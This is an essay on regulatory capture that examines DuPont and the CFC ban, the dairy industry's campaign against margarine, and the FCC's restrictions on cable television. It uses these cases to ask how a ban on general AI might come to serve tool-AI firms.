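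Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires proof of three things: that regulation moves away from the public interest, that it consistently or repeatedly favours the regulated industry, and that the shift comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". So a rule that matches an industry's wishes is not enough to prove capture. They write in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that the match could come from ordinary political representation, or from public and private interests that happen to coincide.

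The "public interest" is hard to define, so Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that investigators might instead judge an agency against the purpose Congress wrote into a statute. Suppose a law bans general AI until three independent laboratories have shown that they can control it. Three laboratories do so, but the agency demands another test, and then another after they pass that one. This would be suspicious, though an anxious agency might do the same without any lobbying. The case for capture would be much stronger if records showed that a tool-AI trade association had drafted the tests to delay its rivals and pressed the agency to adopt them.

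Carpenter's benchmark works less well if the firms influenced the statute itself, because the statute's stated purpose might then already favour them. The benchmark is also less useful for a permanent ban, because keeping the ban would always be faithful to the text, even after the danger had passed.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A ban can also be both well justified and profitable for a firm that supports it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The American firm DuPont sold them as Freon and made roughly a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence, but it promised to stop production if credible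 science established a threat to health.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When the EPA considered wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them and soon cut back its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. DuPont and the alliance endorsed international limits in September 1986, before researchers had established the cause of the ozone loss. A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

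DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. Three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's promise, and in early March 1988 he replied that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

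James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont changed sides because it expected a ban on CFCs to give it a competitive advantage. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make. Substitutes would sell for more, and DuPont had the research staff to develop them, but few customers would pay extra while CFCs remained legal. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some European officials wondered at the time whether American firms secretly had substitutes ready.

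DuPont had no such product ready in 1986 and estimated that developing one would take about five years. It may also have had a more defensive commercial motive. An environmental group had sued the EPA to force it to act, and American producers feared a repeat of 1978, when most other countries did not follow the American ban. A treaty would at least restrict their foreign competitors too. Others put more weight on the science and on the company's promise, which would have been embarrassing to break.

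The dates suggest that the two decisions had different reasons. In 1986 the science was still unsettled, but the threat of American regulation was growing, so a commercial explanation fits well. The 1988 announcement came so soon after Heckert's refusal and the panel's report that the new evidence very probably mattered. But the treaty was already set to eliminate half of the market, so giving up the other half cost less.

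The rule still created rent for existing producers. The EPA gave them allowances based on their 1986 output and recognised that scarcity could bring them billions of dollars in windfall profits. Congress began taxing the chemicals in 1990. DuPont and other producers also argued for long-term use of HCFCs, substitutes that still damage ozone, but less.

By Carpenter and Moss's definition, DuPont's support for the phase-out was not capture, because the phase-out served the public. Scientists projected in a 2022 assessment for the United Nations that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The lobbying over HCFCs is a better candidate for capture, at least if it delayed their removal for longer than users needed.

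A tool-only regime would differ from this case in two ways. DuPont gave up a product it was selling, whereas many tool firms would support a ban on something they had never made. Second, scientists could check their predictions by measuring the ozone layer. If nobody may build general AI, there may be no equally direct way to measure how dangerous it would be, and a firm that wanted to keep the ban could go on citing the uncertainty.

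### How to tell a safety argument from a protective one

A firm with a selfish motive may still be right about the danger, so these signs can help readers judge its motive but not whether its argument is correct.

The most useful test of a firm's concern about safety is whether it accepts limits on its own product. Suppose a contract-checking company says that autonomous AI is dangerous, then releases a version that negotiates and signs contracts by itself. Its concern about autonomy is easier to believe if it supports audits of that version. If it wants audits only for more capable systems, it may be protecting its sales. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute makes this kind of criticism of OpenAI in *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI*, saying that its calls for regulation leave out everything it already sells.

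Neither response is conclusive. The company could sincerely believe its own system is safer. A large firm might also welcome an audit that costs it little but drives out smaller competitors, as in Salop and Scheffman's model. Accepting a limit is stronger evidence when the limit costs the firm more than it costs its rivals.

It also helps to ask the firm in advance what evidence would change its mind. DuPont's promise was vague, but it gave the senators something to hold the company to in 1988. A tool-AI firm could state which tests a general AI would have to pass before the firm would support repealing the ban. If a system passed and the firm immediately wanted harder tests, it would need to explain what new danger justified them.

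The drafting of a rule can also suggest that bootleggers and Baptists are at work. Yandle's clues include requirements to use one particular technology, stricter standards for new sources than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever existed before the rule. An argument about danger should normally apply equally to old and new systems with the same abilities. A firm may have an honest reason for wanting an exemption, such as the cost of rebuilding software that hospitals already depend on, but it should then be able to accept an end date.

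The timing of a firm's warnings about general AI can help show whether profit motivates them. Profit is a less likely explanation if the founders began warning years before they had anything to sell, and a more likely one if they began in the month a cheaper rival appeared. Timing is little help in judging companies founded after a ban, since they would have had a stake in it from their first day.

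A firm's spending and data are easier to check than its beliefs. If the firm publishes its grants to campaigners and lets outside researchers see the results it cites against general AI, others can check whether it has paid for only one side of the evidence. Legislators would have little reason to rely on the firm's word if it kept its grants and results secret, even though it could still be sincere.

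## How did the dairy industry keep margarine restricted?

Napoleon III of France offered a prize for a cheap butter substitute that would feed the navy and the poor, and the chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès worked out a formula for margarine in the late 1860s. *The Butter Industry in the United States* (Wiest, 1916) describes how Mège-Mouriès separated a soft oil from beef fat and churned it with milk, water and a yellow dye. A New York company began making the product in 1873 and called it oleomargarine.

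American dairy farmers soon asked for laws against margarine, saying that it was unhealthy and that shopkeepers were passing it off as butter. Special taxes and colour rules followed, and the federal ones lasted until 1950, long after the health claim had stopped being persuasive.

### How much truth the claims had

The complaint about fraud was well founded at first. Makers coloured all early margarine yellow, and it closely resembled butter, so a dishonest grocer could sell it at butter's price. Dewees (1939), in *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the US Department of Agriculture, quotes Eastburn Reeder, a member of Pennsylvania's Board of Agriculture. In 1877 Reeder asked only that makers not sell margarine as butter, and he thought that if they ever made something better than butter, it should fetch a higher price.

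The first state laws against fraud, passed from 1877, achieved little because nobody had the job of enforcing them. In 1884, New York created a dairy commissioner to do that job. By then farmers were also asking for outright bans. In May 1886, 24 states had margarine laws, and seven of them aimed to keep the product out completely.

The claim that margarine was unhealthy had much less evidence behind it. A Paris health council approved margarine in 1872, provided it wasn't sold as butter, after a favourable report found that it kept better than butter. A commission of the French Academy of Medicine objected that margarine was harder to digest and wanted to limit it to some uses in cooking. American opponents went much further. *Oleomargarine and Butterine* (1886), a 25-cent pamphlet, called margarine "the most gigantic swindle of modern times" and argued that it was unwholesome. It also had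 chapters on the damage to dairy farming and the falling price of butter.

Buyers in this period had good reason to distrust manufactured food, though dairy products were among the worst. Wiest describes how dealers in New York watered down and sold milk from diseased cows fed on distillery waste. Some margarine may well have contained bad fat too. Much later, margarine had a health problem that the dairymen had not alleged. Twentieth-century makers hardened vegetable oils by a process that created trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease.

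Wiest concluded that the main force behind dairy legislation was "not ethical but economic". *The War on Margarine* (2002), from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, similarly dismisses the concern about fraud as a cover. According to a historical account by ATF, the federal agency for alcohol, tobacco and firearms, dairymen both feared that margarine would deceive buyers and wanted to protect their market share. ATF's account is more convincing for the early years, because the two motives were hard to separate then. Whenever a grocer sold margarine as butter, he cheated a customer and a farmer lost a sale, so the dairy farmer could be both the bootlegger and the Baptist in Yandle's terms.

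### The federal tax and the Powell case

In 1886 Congress considered a national tax on margarine. The Congressional Record lists petitions for the tax, including one from citizens of Milford, Pennsylvania, and against it, including one from Pittsburgh's Grain and Flour Exchange. The Senate passed the bill by 38 votes to 24, according to *49th Congress > Senate > Vote 268* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. In *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, the economic historian Dupré (1999) calls margarine the first domestic food that the US federal government regulated.

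The Oleomargarine Act taxed American margarine at 2 cents a pound and imports at 15 cents. It also charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. The flat fee was hardest on small shops. A grocer who sold 2,400 pounds of margarine a year paid 2 cents a pound in fees, as much as the tax on American margarine, and a grocer who sold less paid more per pound. The Act also gave the Treasury a chemist and a microscopist to test butter samples for margarine.

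The margarine industry survived the tax. Wiest's figures, from census and tax records, show 15 factories in 1880, 12 in 1890 and 24 in 1900. He thought the tax partly explained the early fall, but warned that the census may have missed some factories.

Some states had already gone beyond taxation. In 1885, Pennsylvania passed a law "for the protection of the public health" that banned every butter substitute not made from milk or cream. A Harrisburg grocer named Powell sold two packages of margarine anyway. They were labeled "Oleomargarine Butter" in half-inch letters, and the buyer knew what he was getting. At his trial, Powell offered to prove that the margarine was clean and as wholesome as butter, using testimony from a professor who had watched it being made. The judge refused to hear the evidence and fined him $100.

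Powell appealed to the US Supreme Court and lost again in *Powell v. Pennsylvania* (1888). Justice Harlan reasoned that even if Powell's own margarine was wholesome, most margarine on the market might not be. He wrote that the Court had to assume Pennsylvania's legislators had investigated and had reasonable grounds for their ban. Anyone who thought the law unwise, he said, should appeal "to the legislature, or to the ballot-box, not to the judiciary".

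Justice Field dissented, pointing out that the law's title mentioned health and fraud but its text banned a healthy product that Powell had sold honestly. New York's highest court had already struck down a very similar ban in *People v. Marx*, and Field quoted that court's complaint that people too poor to buy butter would have to "eat their bread unbuttered". The New York judges had also asked what would stop margarine makers from banning butter if they gained control of a legislature.

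Under Powell, a state could ban margarine for health reasons without proving that it was unhealthy. Judges did not have to hear a seller's evidence that it was safe, so sellers had to persuade legislators instead, who also heard from dairy farmers.

The victory was incomplete, partly because of the tax that the dairy industry had wanted. Congress had recognised margarine as a lawful article of commerce by taxing it. So the US Supreme Court held in *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania* (1898) that Pennsylvania's ban could not stop people from bringing margarine in from other states and selling it in its original package.

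### Why yellow mattered

States that could not keep margarine out could still control its color. In 1886, New Jersey passed what seems to have been the first law against yellow margarine, and by 1902 more than half the states had one. In *Plumley v. Massachusetts* (1894), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to apply such a law to margarine from other states.

A few states tried to make margarine repulsive by requiring it to be pink. Minnesota, which had banned margarine in 1885, adopted this rule in 1891, and it effectively ended sales in the state during the 1890s, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota’s Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*. The Supreme Court rejected New Hampshire's version in 1898, because allowing a product to be sold only in a form that nobody would buy amounted to banning it. States could still forbid yellow margarine.

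Dairies also dyed their butter. In 1911 the federal tax commissioner noted that margarine makers had been using the same kinds of colouring that dairies generally used. A yellow colour therefore didn't prove that a product was butter. Buyers expected yellow, and the colour laws let only dairies meet that expectation.

In 1902, Congress set the tax on artificially coloured margarine at 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent. It also cut the annual tax on retailers who sold only uncoloured margarine from $48 to $6. The House had earlier rejected a substitute for the bill by 163 votes to 116, according to Voteview.

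A family could avoid the higher tax by buying white margarine and mixing in dye at home, which federal rules allowed. Lane (2022) recalls in *Stomping the Margarine* that this was extra work butter did not require. Customers could pay more, do the mixing, or eat margarine that looked like lard. Margarine stayed legal, but each of these options made butter more attractive, much as a costly product standard can help a dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model.

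A colour rule was also easier to defend than a health ban, because its supporters did not have to show that margarine hurt anyone. They could say that a yellow spread might deceive people, which stayed true however wholesome the spread became. Labels were an obvious alternative, and Powell's packages had carried them, but they did not help restaurant customers, who saw only the spread on the table. That was a fair reason for some rule about restaurants, but a poor one for taxing yellow margarine forty times as heavily even when it was sold in a marked box.

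Margarine makers challenged the tax, but in *McCray v. United States* (1904) the Supreme Court declined to consider why Congress had imposed it. If a law was a tax on its face, the judges would not strike it down for being oppressive or even destructive.

The gap between the two rates created new fraud, because anyone who secretly dyed white margarine could evade nearly 10 cents a pound in tax. The Bureau of Internal Revenue reported almost 2,000 violations in 1911 and blamed the double rate, which it said had corrupted "great numbers of American citizens". It urged Congress to adopt a single rate, and calculated that 2 cents a pound would have raised about $1.8 million more that year. Congress kept the two rates, and the dairy industry's protection depended on the gap between them.

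Manufacturers also found naturally yellow vegetable oils, and argued that margarine made with them was not "artificially" coloured. The dispute lasted until 1931, when Congress applied the higher tax to margarine that was yellow for any reason. According to Voteview, the vote was 302 to 101 in the House and 68 to 9 in the Senate. The majorities were much larger than in 1886, although Congress was now voting on a narrower question. Some of the naturally yellow oil, such as palm oil, was imported, so American cotton and cattle farmers had less reason to object. The 1931 bill's sponsor, Elbert Brigham, came from Vermont, and the sponsor listed for the 1886 bill, Warner Miller, came from New York, both important dairy states.

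By this time little remained of the original complaints. Wisconsin's Supreme Court found in 1926 that nobody had sold margarine as butter in the state for many years. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, acted against a cooperative creamery association whose members had called butter substitutes "injurious to public health". In 1932 it ordered two other organisations to stop claiming that margarine was filthy or unfit to eat. It had also made margarine companies drop misleading slogans such as "churned especially for lovers of good butter". Thirty-two states still prohibited the sale of yellow margarine in January 1939.

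### Who wanted the state taxes

From 1929 states began adding their own taxes on margarine. Dewees reports that supporters now said openly that they wanted to protect the dairy industry. By June 1935 half the states had a tax, but the taxes varied with what local farmers produced.

| State tax, January 1939 | States | Change in licensed dealers, 1927–28 to 1936–37 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents on all uncoloured margarine | Idaho, Iowa, Utah | −51.5% |
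| 10 cents on all margarine | North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee | −91.3% |
| 15 cents on all margarine | Washington, Wisconsin | −99.8% |
| Tax on margarine with too little animal fat | Minnesota, Nebraska, Wyoming | −41.3% |
| Tax only on margarine with certain foreign oils | Twelve states, mostly southern | +59.6% |
| No tax | The remaining 24 states and Washington, DC | +10.7% |

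Minnesota, Nebraska and Wyoming, which raised a lot of cattle, exempted margarine from tax if it contained enough animal fat. Nearly all the cotton-growing states exempted margarine made from American oils, including cottonseed oil. These exemptions fit Stigler's theory well because they matched the interests of each state's farmers, and they are much the same kind of evidence as his comparison of truck weights. Oklahoma and Tennessee fit less well, because they taxed all margarine.

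Dewees had no reliable sales figures for individual states, so she used the number of licensed dealers as a rough guide. In Washington and Wisconsin together, the number fell from 8,993 to 14. A drop that large is hard to explain without the 15-cent tax, but smaller changes are harder to attribute to taxes because shops could have closed or opened for other reasons during the Depression. A tax's effect also depended on the price of butter. A federal court threw out Kentucky's 10-cent tax in 1933 because it was destroying margarine sales, but the judges accepted that margarine could have absorbed the same tax in ordinary times, when butter cost more.

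The US Supreme Court upheld Washington's tax in 1934, although it accepted that the brand in question was "a nutritious and pure article of food". The ruling let states tax a safe product almost out of existence without claiming that it was dangerous.

Voters were less willing than legislators to restrict margarine. Oregon's voters rejected restrictions in 1920, 1924, 1932 and 1933. Voters in California, Colorado and Washington also rejected them in referendums, though Oklahoma's voters kept their 10-cent tax. Unlike the elections Stigler described, a referendum let people vote on margarine alone, and they often voted against restricting the cheaper food.

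### Margarine gets its own farmers

For years, margarine's opponents could describe it as a foreign product because it contained so much coconut oil. In 1933, coconut oil made up 75 percent of its fats and oils, and cottonseed oil only 9 percent. *Oleomargarine* (Abbott, 1922), a bulletin from the margarine manufacturers' institute, had described it as made from "the food products of American Agriculture", although manufacturers were using increasing amounts of coconut oil at the time.

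Taxes on foreign oils then led margarine makers to use more American oils. States passed these taxes in quick succession between 1933 and 1935, and Congress taxed coconut oil in 1934. By June 1935 cottonseed oil's share of the fats and oils in margarine had risen to 32 percent, and the amount used had grown from 18 million to 100 million pounds. In 1937 American vegetable oils, mainly cottonseed and soybean, supplied almost 65 percent. When livestock owners and cottonseed-oil makers objected to the colour tax around 1900, a congressional committee saw no great harm to either group in the bill. By the late 1930s cotton and soybean farmers had a large market to defend, and legislators in their states had often written laws to promote their oils.

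Iowa's dairymen also objected to research that might have informed consumers and legislators about margarine. During the Second World War, Oswald Brownlee, a researcher at Iowa State College, wrote a pamphlet arguing that margarine was as nutritious and palatable as butter and more sensible in wartime. According to Time's *The Butter Atheist*, the dairymen protested that the 35-page pamphlet had endangered the nation's whole food programme.

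Butter prices rose steeply in the 1940s, which gave more households a reason to notice the tax on yellow margarine. A family that ate a pound a week would have paid $5.20 a year if the makers passed on the full tax of 10 cents a pound. Consumer and women's organisations campaigned for repeal, and southern members of Congress took up the cause. President Truman signed the repeal on 16 March 1950, as American Heritage's *The Lower-Priced Spread* recounts. Congress dealt with the remaining risk of deception through rules that cost far less than the tax. Yellow margarine had to be clearly labelled. Restaurants that served it had to tell customers so on a sign or the menu, and either label each serving or cut it into triangles.

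Pressure for repeal in the late 1940s came from farmers, consumers and high butter prices, so it is impossible to tell from the repeal alone which mattered most. The pattern of state taxes suggests that the farmers were important. They brought margarine the support of rural legislators, whom the dairy industry could not easily portray as enemies of agriculture.

Federal repeal did not remove the state colour bans. The last, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, were gone by 1967, according to Classic City News. Wisconsin had many dairy farmers and very few people with a financial interest in margarine. Wisconsin factories made 9 million pounds of it in the year to June 1930. The state introduced a $1,000 annual fee for manufacturers in 1931, and reported no production after that year. A restriction can last longer if it drives out the local businesses that would have lobbied against it.

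### Canada's longer ban

Canada banned margarine entirely in 1886. It suspended the ban in 1917, during wartime butter shortages, and restored it in 1923, according to Mental Floss. By then Canadians had been eating margarine legally for about six years, which should have made the ban harder to restore if it had rested on a fear for public health.

The Supreme Court of Canada ended the ban on margarine in December 1948. The judges saw the ban as protection for the dairy trade, and held that the federal parliament could not use its criminal law power for that purpose. The decision left margarine to the provinces, and Quebec kept its rule against yellow margarine until 2008. Dupré, who explains both countries' laws with the interest-group theory of government, describes Canada's policy as stricter and longer-lasting than the American one. This may be partly because Canada had no cotton farmers,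 though its courts and federal system also shaped the outcome.

### If the danger is catastrophic

The dairy industry's record suggests that if the case for banning general AI became weak, tool-AI firms might still defend the ban for reasons that had little to do with its original purpose. Dairymen first argued that margarine was poisonous, then that it deceived buyers, and finally that restricting it protected farm incomes. Tool-AI firms might also accept a rule that left general AI legal but unattractive. The record gives no reason to think that the safety case for the ban is weak to begin with.

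It was also easy to learn whether margarine was safe, because people could eat it in one state while another banned it, and a bad batch would have harmed a limited number of them. Advocates of a ban on general AI fear a failure that nobody could reverse. If they are right, legislators could reasonably keep the ban on much weaker evidence than Pennsylvania needed for margarine, and put the burden of proof on the developer.

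The same caution would help a firm that wanted the ban to last. Powell could offer a witness who had watched his margarine being made, and Canada's wartime suspension of its ban let the public try margarine. But a country that suspended a ban on general AI for six years to see what happened would take the risk that the ban was meant to prevent.

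## How did broadcasters keep cable television restricted?

American broadcasters argued that cable television would ruin local stations, and that people who couldn't get or afford cable would then lose free television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, accepted much of this argument and restricted cable through most of the 1960s and 1970s, so broadcasters did not have to argue that cable was unsafe.

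### From mountaintop antennas to imported stations

Broadcasters welcomed cable at first because it brought them viewers their signals could not reach. The FCC stopped licensing new television stations in 1948 while it planned a national system, and did not finish the plan until 1952. According to Reason, only 16 stations were on the air when licensing stopped, which left much of the country without a signal. In some of these places, businesses put up antennas on high ground and ran wires from them to homes for a fee.

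Cable also sold well in towns that had local stations. Clarksburg and Fairmont, in West Virginia, had two by the 1960s, but hills blocked almost all other signals. Most households in both towns paid for cable, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968).

The conflict started when cable companies used microwave relays to bring in stations from far away. In 1959 only 50 cable systems did this, over distances of up to 300 miles. By 1964 there were 250, and some signals travelled more than 665 miles, according to figures that the US Supreme Court cited in another 1968 case, *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.*

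Local stations made their money from advertising, and advertisers paid for viewers. If a cable system in San Diego carried stations from Los Angeles, some San Diego viewers would watch those instead, and the local stations' advertising time would be worth less. The loss could be larger if both cities' stations showed the same network programmes and the cable picture was clearer. The cable company also paid nothing for the programmes it carried, while the San Diego stations had to buy many of theirs.

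### A family station in Wyoming

In 1959 the FCC declined to regulate cable. It reasoned that a cable system was neither a broadcaster nor a common carrier (a business, such as a telephone company, that carries other people's messages). It also said it could not tell where the harm to stations would begin. It asked Congress for new powers, and the Senate debated a bill and sent it back to committee.

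The FCC did have power over microwave relays, and stations began asking it to block relays that served cable systems. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1960) reported that the FCC had granted such protests from stations in Georgia, Texas, Montana and Wyoming. The Wyoming case became the precedent. A company called Carter Mountain wanted to relay distant stations' signals to cable systems in Riverton, Lander and Thermopolis, and KWRB-TV, a family-run station in Riverton, objected. The FCC official who heard the evidence recommended rejecting the protest. In 1962 the commissioners overruled him and refused the permit, predicting that the relay would lead to the station's "demise".

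In *Carter Mountain Transmission Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1963), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal and described who would have been harmed if KWRB closed. About 74,000 people lived in the station's area. Some 40,000 lived where cable companies could not afford to run wires, and would have had no television. Another 24,000 lived in towns with cable but would have had to pay for it.

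If the prediction was right, this was a real harm to the public. KWRB had lost money every year since it opened in December 1957, and its owners had apparently never drawn a salary. But its losses were shrinking, partly because fewer people were subscribing to cable. The FCC also told Carter Mountain that it could apply again if the cable systems agreed to carry KWRB and not to duplicate its programmes. That condition would have solved much of the problem without keeping the distant stations out.

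### The hundred largest markets

In 1965 the FCC made this condition a general rule for cable systems that used microwave. These systems had to carry local stations, and could not show a local station's programme from another source within 15 days before or after the station broadcast it. Two commissioners, Loevinger and Bartley, dissented. TV&C (1965), a cable trade magazine, printed a speech to the House of Representatives in which the speaker called the approach "piece-meal" and complained that it was about fair competition between two industries.

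In 1966 the FCC went much further, extending its rules to all cable systems and prohibiting them from bringing distant stations into the 100 largest television markets, home to about 86 percent of households with a television by the late 1970s. Systems could keep the service they already offered on 15 February 1966. Anyone else had to prove at a full hearing that importing a station would be good for the public, and in particular for the "healthy maintenance" of local television broadcasting.

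The FCC was especially worried that cable would take viewers from ultra-high-frequency (UHF) stations before those stations could establish themselves. It had set aside room for 1,544 UHF stations because it wanted more local and educational television, but only 90 were operating in December 1964. Their pictures were worse than those of older stations, and many were losing money.

Thirteen days after the FCC adopted the 1966 rules, the owner of a San Diego station asked it to stop local cable companies from spreading Los Angeles stations to new neighbourhoods. The FCC ordered a temporary halt without holding a hearing. The cable companies challenged its authority, but in *Southwestern Cable* the Supreme Court held that the FCC could regulate cable as far as this was "reasonably ancillary" to its duties towards broadcasting. The judges knew that experts disagreed about the damage cable would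 do to broadcasting, but accepted that the FCC could act before the damage happened.

By then an FCC examiner had held the hearing and concluded that permanent limits in San Diego were unwarranted. The commissioners kept the temporary limits while they considered his decision. They later barred cable systems there from expanding beyond where they stood in August 1966, with an exception for one system. The cable companies challenged that order in the D.C. Circuit in *Midwest Television, Inc. v. FCC*.

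In late 1968 the FCC stopped holding hearings on new imports of distant stations into the large markets. Instead, it tried letting cable companies there import a station if that station consented. Almost every station refused, and people in the industry called the period that followed the "freeze".

The White House eventually negotiated a compromise between broadcasters, cable companies and programme owners, which the FCC's *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972) reproduced as an appendix. Cable systems in the 50 largest markets could now offer three network stations and three independent ones, including local stations. The quota of independents was two in the next 50 markets and one in smaller markets. If local stations already filled the quota, systems in large markets could import up to two more independents.

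The compromise also covered syndicated programmes, which producers sell to stations one by one rather than through a network. If a station in one of the 50 largest markets had bought exclusive rights to such a programme, the station could make the local cable company delete the programme from every imported channel, even if the station had no plans to show it.

### Films and sport

The FCC also limited what cable companies could sell on their own channels. In 1969 it saw no need for limits because it had no evidence that pay channels would reach enough homes to matter. Nine months later it changed its mind, and the D.C. Circuit's *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) found its reasons unclear.

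Under the 1975 version of the rules, a pay channel could not show most films between three and ten years old. It could not show a major sports event, such as baseball's World Series, if broadcast television had carried the event in the previous five years. Films and sport together could fill no more than 90 percent of the channel's hours, and it could not carry advertisements.

The FCC wanted to prevent "siphoning", in which pay channels would outbid free television for popular programmes. One commissioner estimated that a subscriber might pay 15 to 30 cents an hour to watch a recent film, while advertisers would pay about 3 cents for each viewer. At those rates, one million subscribers could outbid five to ten million people watching free. But only about half a million homes had pay cable at the time, so two people in each would have had to watch the same film to reach one million.

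The FCC already applied similar limits to pay channels broadcast over the air. Few if any such stations had opened since the FCC authorised them in 1968, and some companies in the *Home Box Office* case blamed the limits for the failure of the business. The FCC did not rebut this claim.

### How much would stations have lost?

A local station's loss depends on how many homes subscribe to cable and how much of their viewing moves to distant stations. Suppose 40 percent of homes subscribe and spend a fifth of their viewing time on distant stations. The local stations then lose 8 percent of their audience (0.40 × 0.20). If revenue falls by the same proportion, a station that earns $1 million a year and spends $950,000 goes from a $50,000 profit to a $30,000 loss. The same percentage loss would have little effect on a prosperous station. A small average loss could therefore still close some stations,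 so the FCC had some reason to worry about weak ones.

Early researchers disagreed widely about how much cable would hurt broadcast stations. The economists Fisher and Ferrall concluded in 1966 that cable could substantially reduce stations' revenues, that many small-market stations could not afford the competition, and that cable would probably discourage many new UHF stations from opening. The FCC admitted in 1965 that it could not measure the effect precisely.

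By the late 1970s the FCC had better evidence of how cable affected local stations. Some cable systems had kept the distant stations they carried before the rules took effect, and economists found that independent stations in those cities had prospered. The FCC's staff also investigated stations that said cable was harming them, or soon would, and found no such harm. The staff concluded in 1979 that unregulated cable would take less than 10 percent of local stations' audiences. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes this inquiry at length in *Malrite T.V. of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981).

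The National Association of Broadcasters commissioned a rival study from Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates. The FCC rejected some of the study's results because its formula was biased towards smaller independent stations. The FCC also asked R. Park, an economist at the research organisation Rand, to redo his analysis to account for the broadcasters' criticisms of his methods, and his results did not change.

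UHF stations, which the rules were supposed to protect, stood to gain from cable because it gave subscribers as clear a picture of them as of any other station. In a 1973 book, the economists Noll, Peck and McGowan found that cable drew more viewers away from network stations, the most profitable part of the industry, than from independents.

This evidence doesn't prove that KWRB would have survived in Riverton. The 10 percent figure was a forecast for stations in general, and the Second Circuit accepted that economists could reasonably disagree about how deregulation would affect the supply of programmes. But the evidence does suggest that the FCC had protected the whole industry from a danger that threatened only its weakest stations.

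### The rules come apart

The first restrictions to fall were the limits on pay cable, which the D.C. Circuit struck down in March 1977. The court ruled that the FCC had exceeded its authority, had no evidence that the rules were needed, and had violated the constitutional right to free speech. It also criticised the agency's procedure, worrying that the public debate might have been "a sham and a fiction" because companies with a stake in the outcome had lobbied commissioners privately, even after the public comment period had closed.

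The FCC's limits on distant stations lasted longer, partly because they were a crude substitute for copyright payments. The Supreme Court had held in 1968 and 1974 that cable companies did not infringe copyright when they carried other people's broadcasts. Broadcasters called this unfair competition, with some justification, since they and the networks spent almost $2.9 billion on producing programmes in 1977. In 1976 Congress gave cable companies an automatic licence to carry the programmes in return for a fee. The FCC then began to review whether it still needed the limits.

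The FCC repealed the limits on distant stations and the exclusivity rule for syndicated programmes on 11 September 1980, according to the National Law Journal. Three commissioners dissented at least in part. Quello, one of the three, called the end of exclusivity "inequitable" and objected that senior members of Congress had asked the FCC to wait. Broadcasters and the major sports leagues challenged the repeal in court, with support from the networks and the film studios. The Second Circuit suspended the repeal in November 1980 but upheld it in June 1981.

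The broadcasters won back part of what they had lost when the FCC restored exclusivity for syndicated programmes in 1988 (*United Video, Inc. v. FCC*).

| Date | Size of the cable industry |
|---|---|
| 1959 | 550 known systems, serving 1.5 to 2 million people |
| Late 1965 | 1,847 systems |
| 1975 | 9.8 million homes, or 14% of those with a television |
| About 1979 | About 14 million homes, or 19% |
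| About 1981 | About 22% of homes |
| Late 1980s | More than half of homes |

(The D.C. Circuit describes the 1975 figure as homes with "access" to cable, but it fits better as a count of subscribers.)

The figure for about 1981 comes from Stern's *The Evolution of Cable Television Regulation*, and the last one from *CATV*, by the economist Thomas Hazlett, which put the industry's yearly revenue at about $14 billion. Cable grew throughout the period of restriction, so the rules only slowed it. The Second Circuit thought they were a large part of why cable was still small and mainly rural in 1970. Studies that the FCC reviewed suggest one mechanism: adding four distant independent stations raised the share of homes that subscribed by at least 9 percentage points on average. But the repeal was not the only cause of the growth that followed. Satellites had made it much cheaper to deliver new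 channels across the country, and in 1984 Congress limited cities' power to control cable prices.

### Capture or a sincere policy?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the rules followed the interests of the main companies involved, and that broadcasters had a dominant influence on the FCC. On this account, the agency left cable alone in the 1950s because broadcasters did not object to it, and intervened once cable began to compete with them. The other explanation is that the FCC believed in localism, its policy that every sizeable community should have its own television station.

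Both explanations predict the timing of the first rules, because cable threatened local stations only after it began to import distant stations' signals. They differ more on where protection should have been strongest. If the FCC mainly cared about local service, it should have protected the stations most likely to close. Fisher and Ferrall thought many of these were in small markets. But the 1966 ban on imports covered the 100 largest markets, where established broadcasters had the most money at stake. The FCC argued, and repeated in 1970, that new UHF stations in those markets needed protection from a competitor that did not have to buy its programmes. The 1972 quotas also fit a concern for local service fairly well, since they were tightest in the smallest markets.

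Localism does much less to explain the limits on pay cable. The FCC did not claim that pay channels would put local stations out of business, and a Hollywood film is no more local on a free channel than on a paid one. By then the agency was defending free access to popular entertainment. That goal is reasonable, but it was a new justification for protecting the same industry, much as happened with the dairy farmers.

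The repeal is hard to reconcile with the capture explanation. If broadcasters had controlled the FCC, it would probably not have spent years collecting evidence against the rules that protected them and then abolished those rules over their objections. An agency that sincerely wanted to protect local stations would do this once it learned that they were safe. Peltzman's version of the economic theory could also explain the repeal, because cable companies had become a larger and better organised interest by 1980. The new copyright law probably mattered too, since it removed the broadcasters' best complaint.

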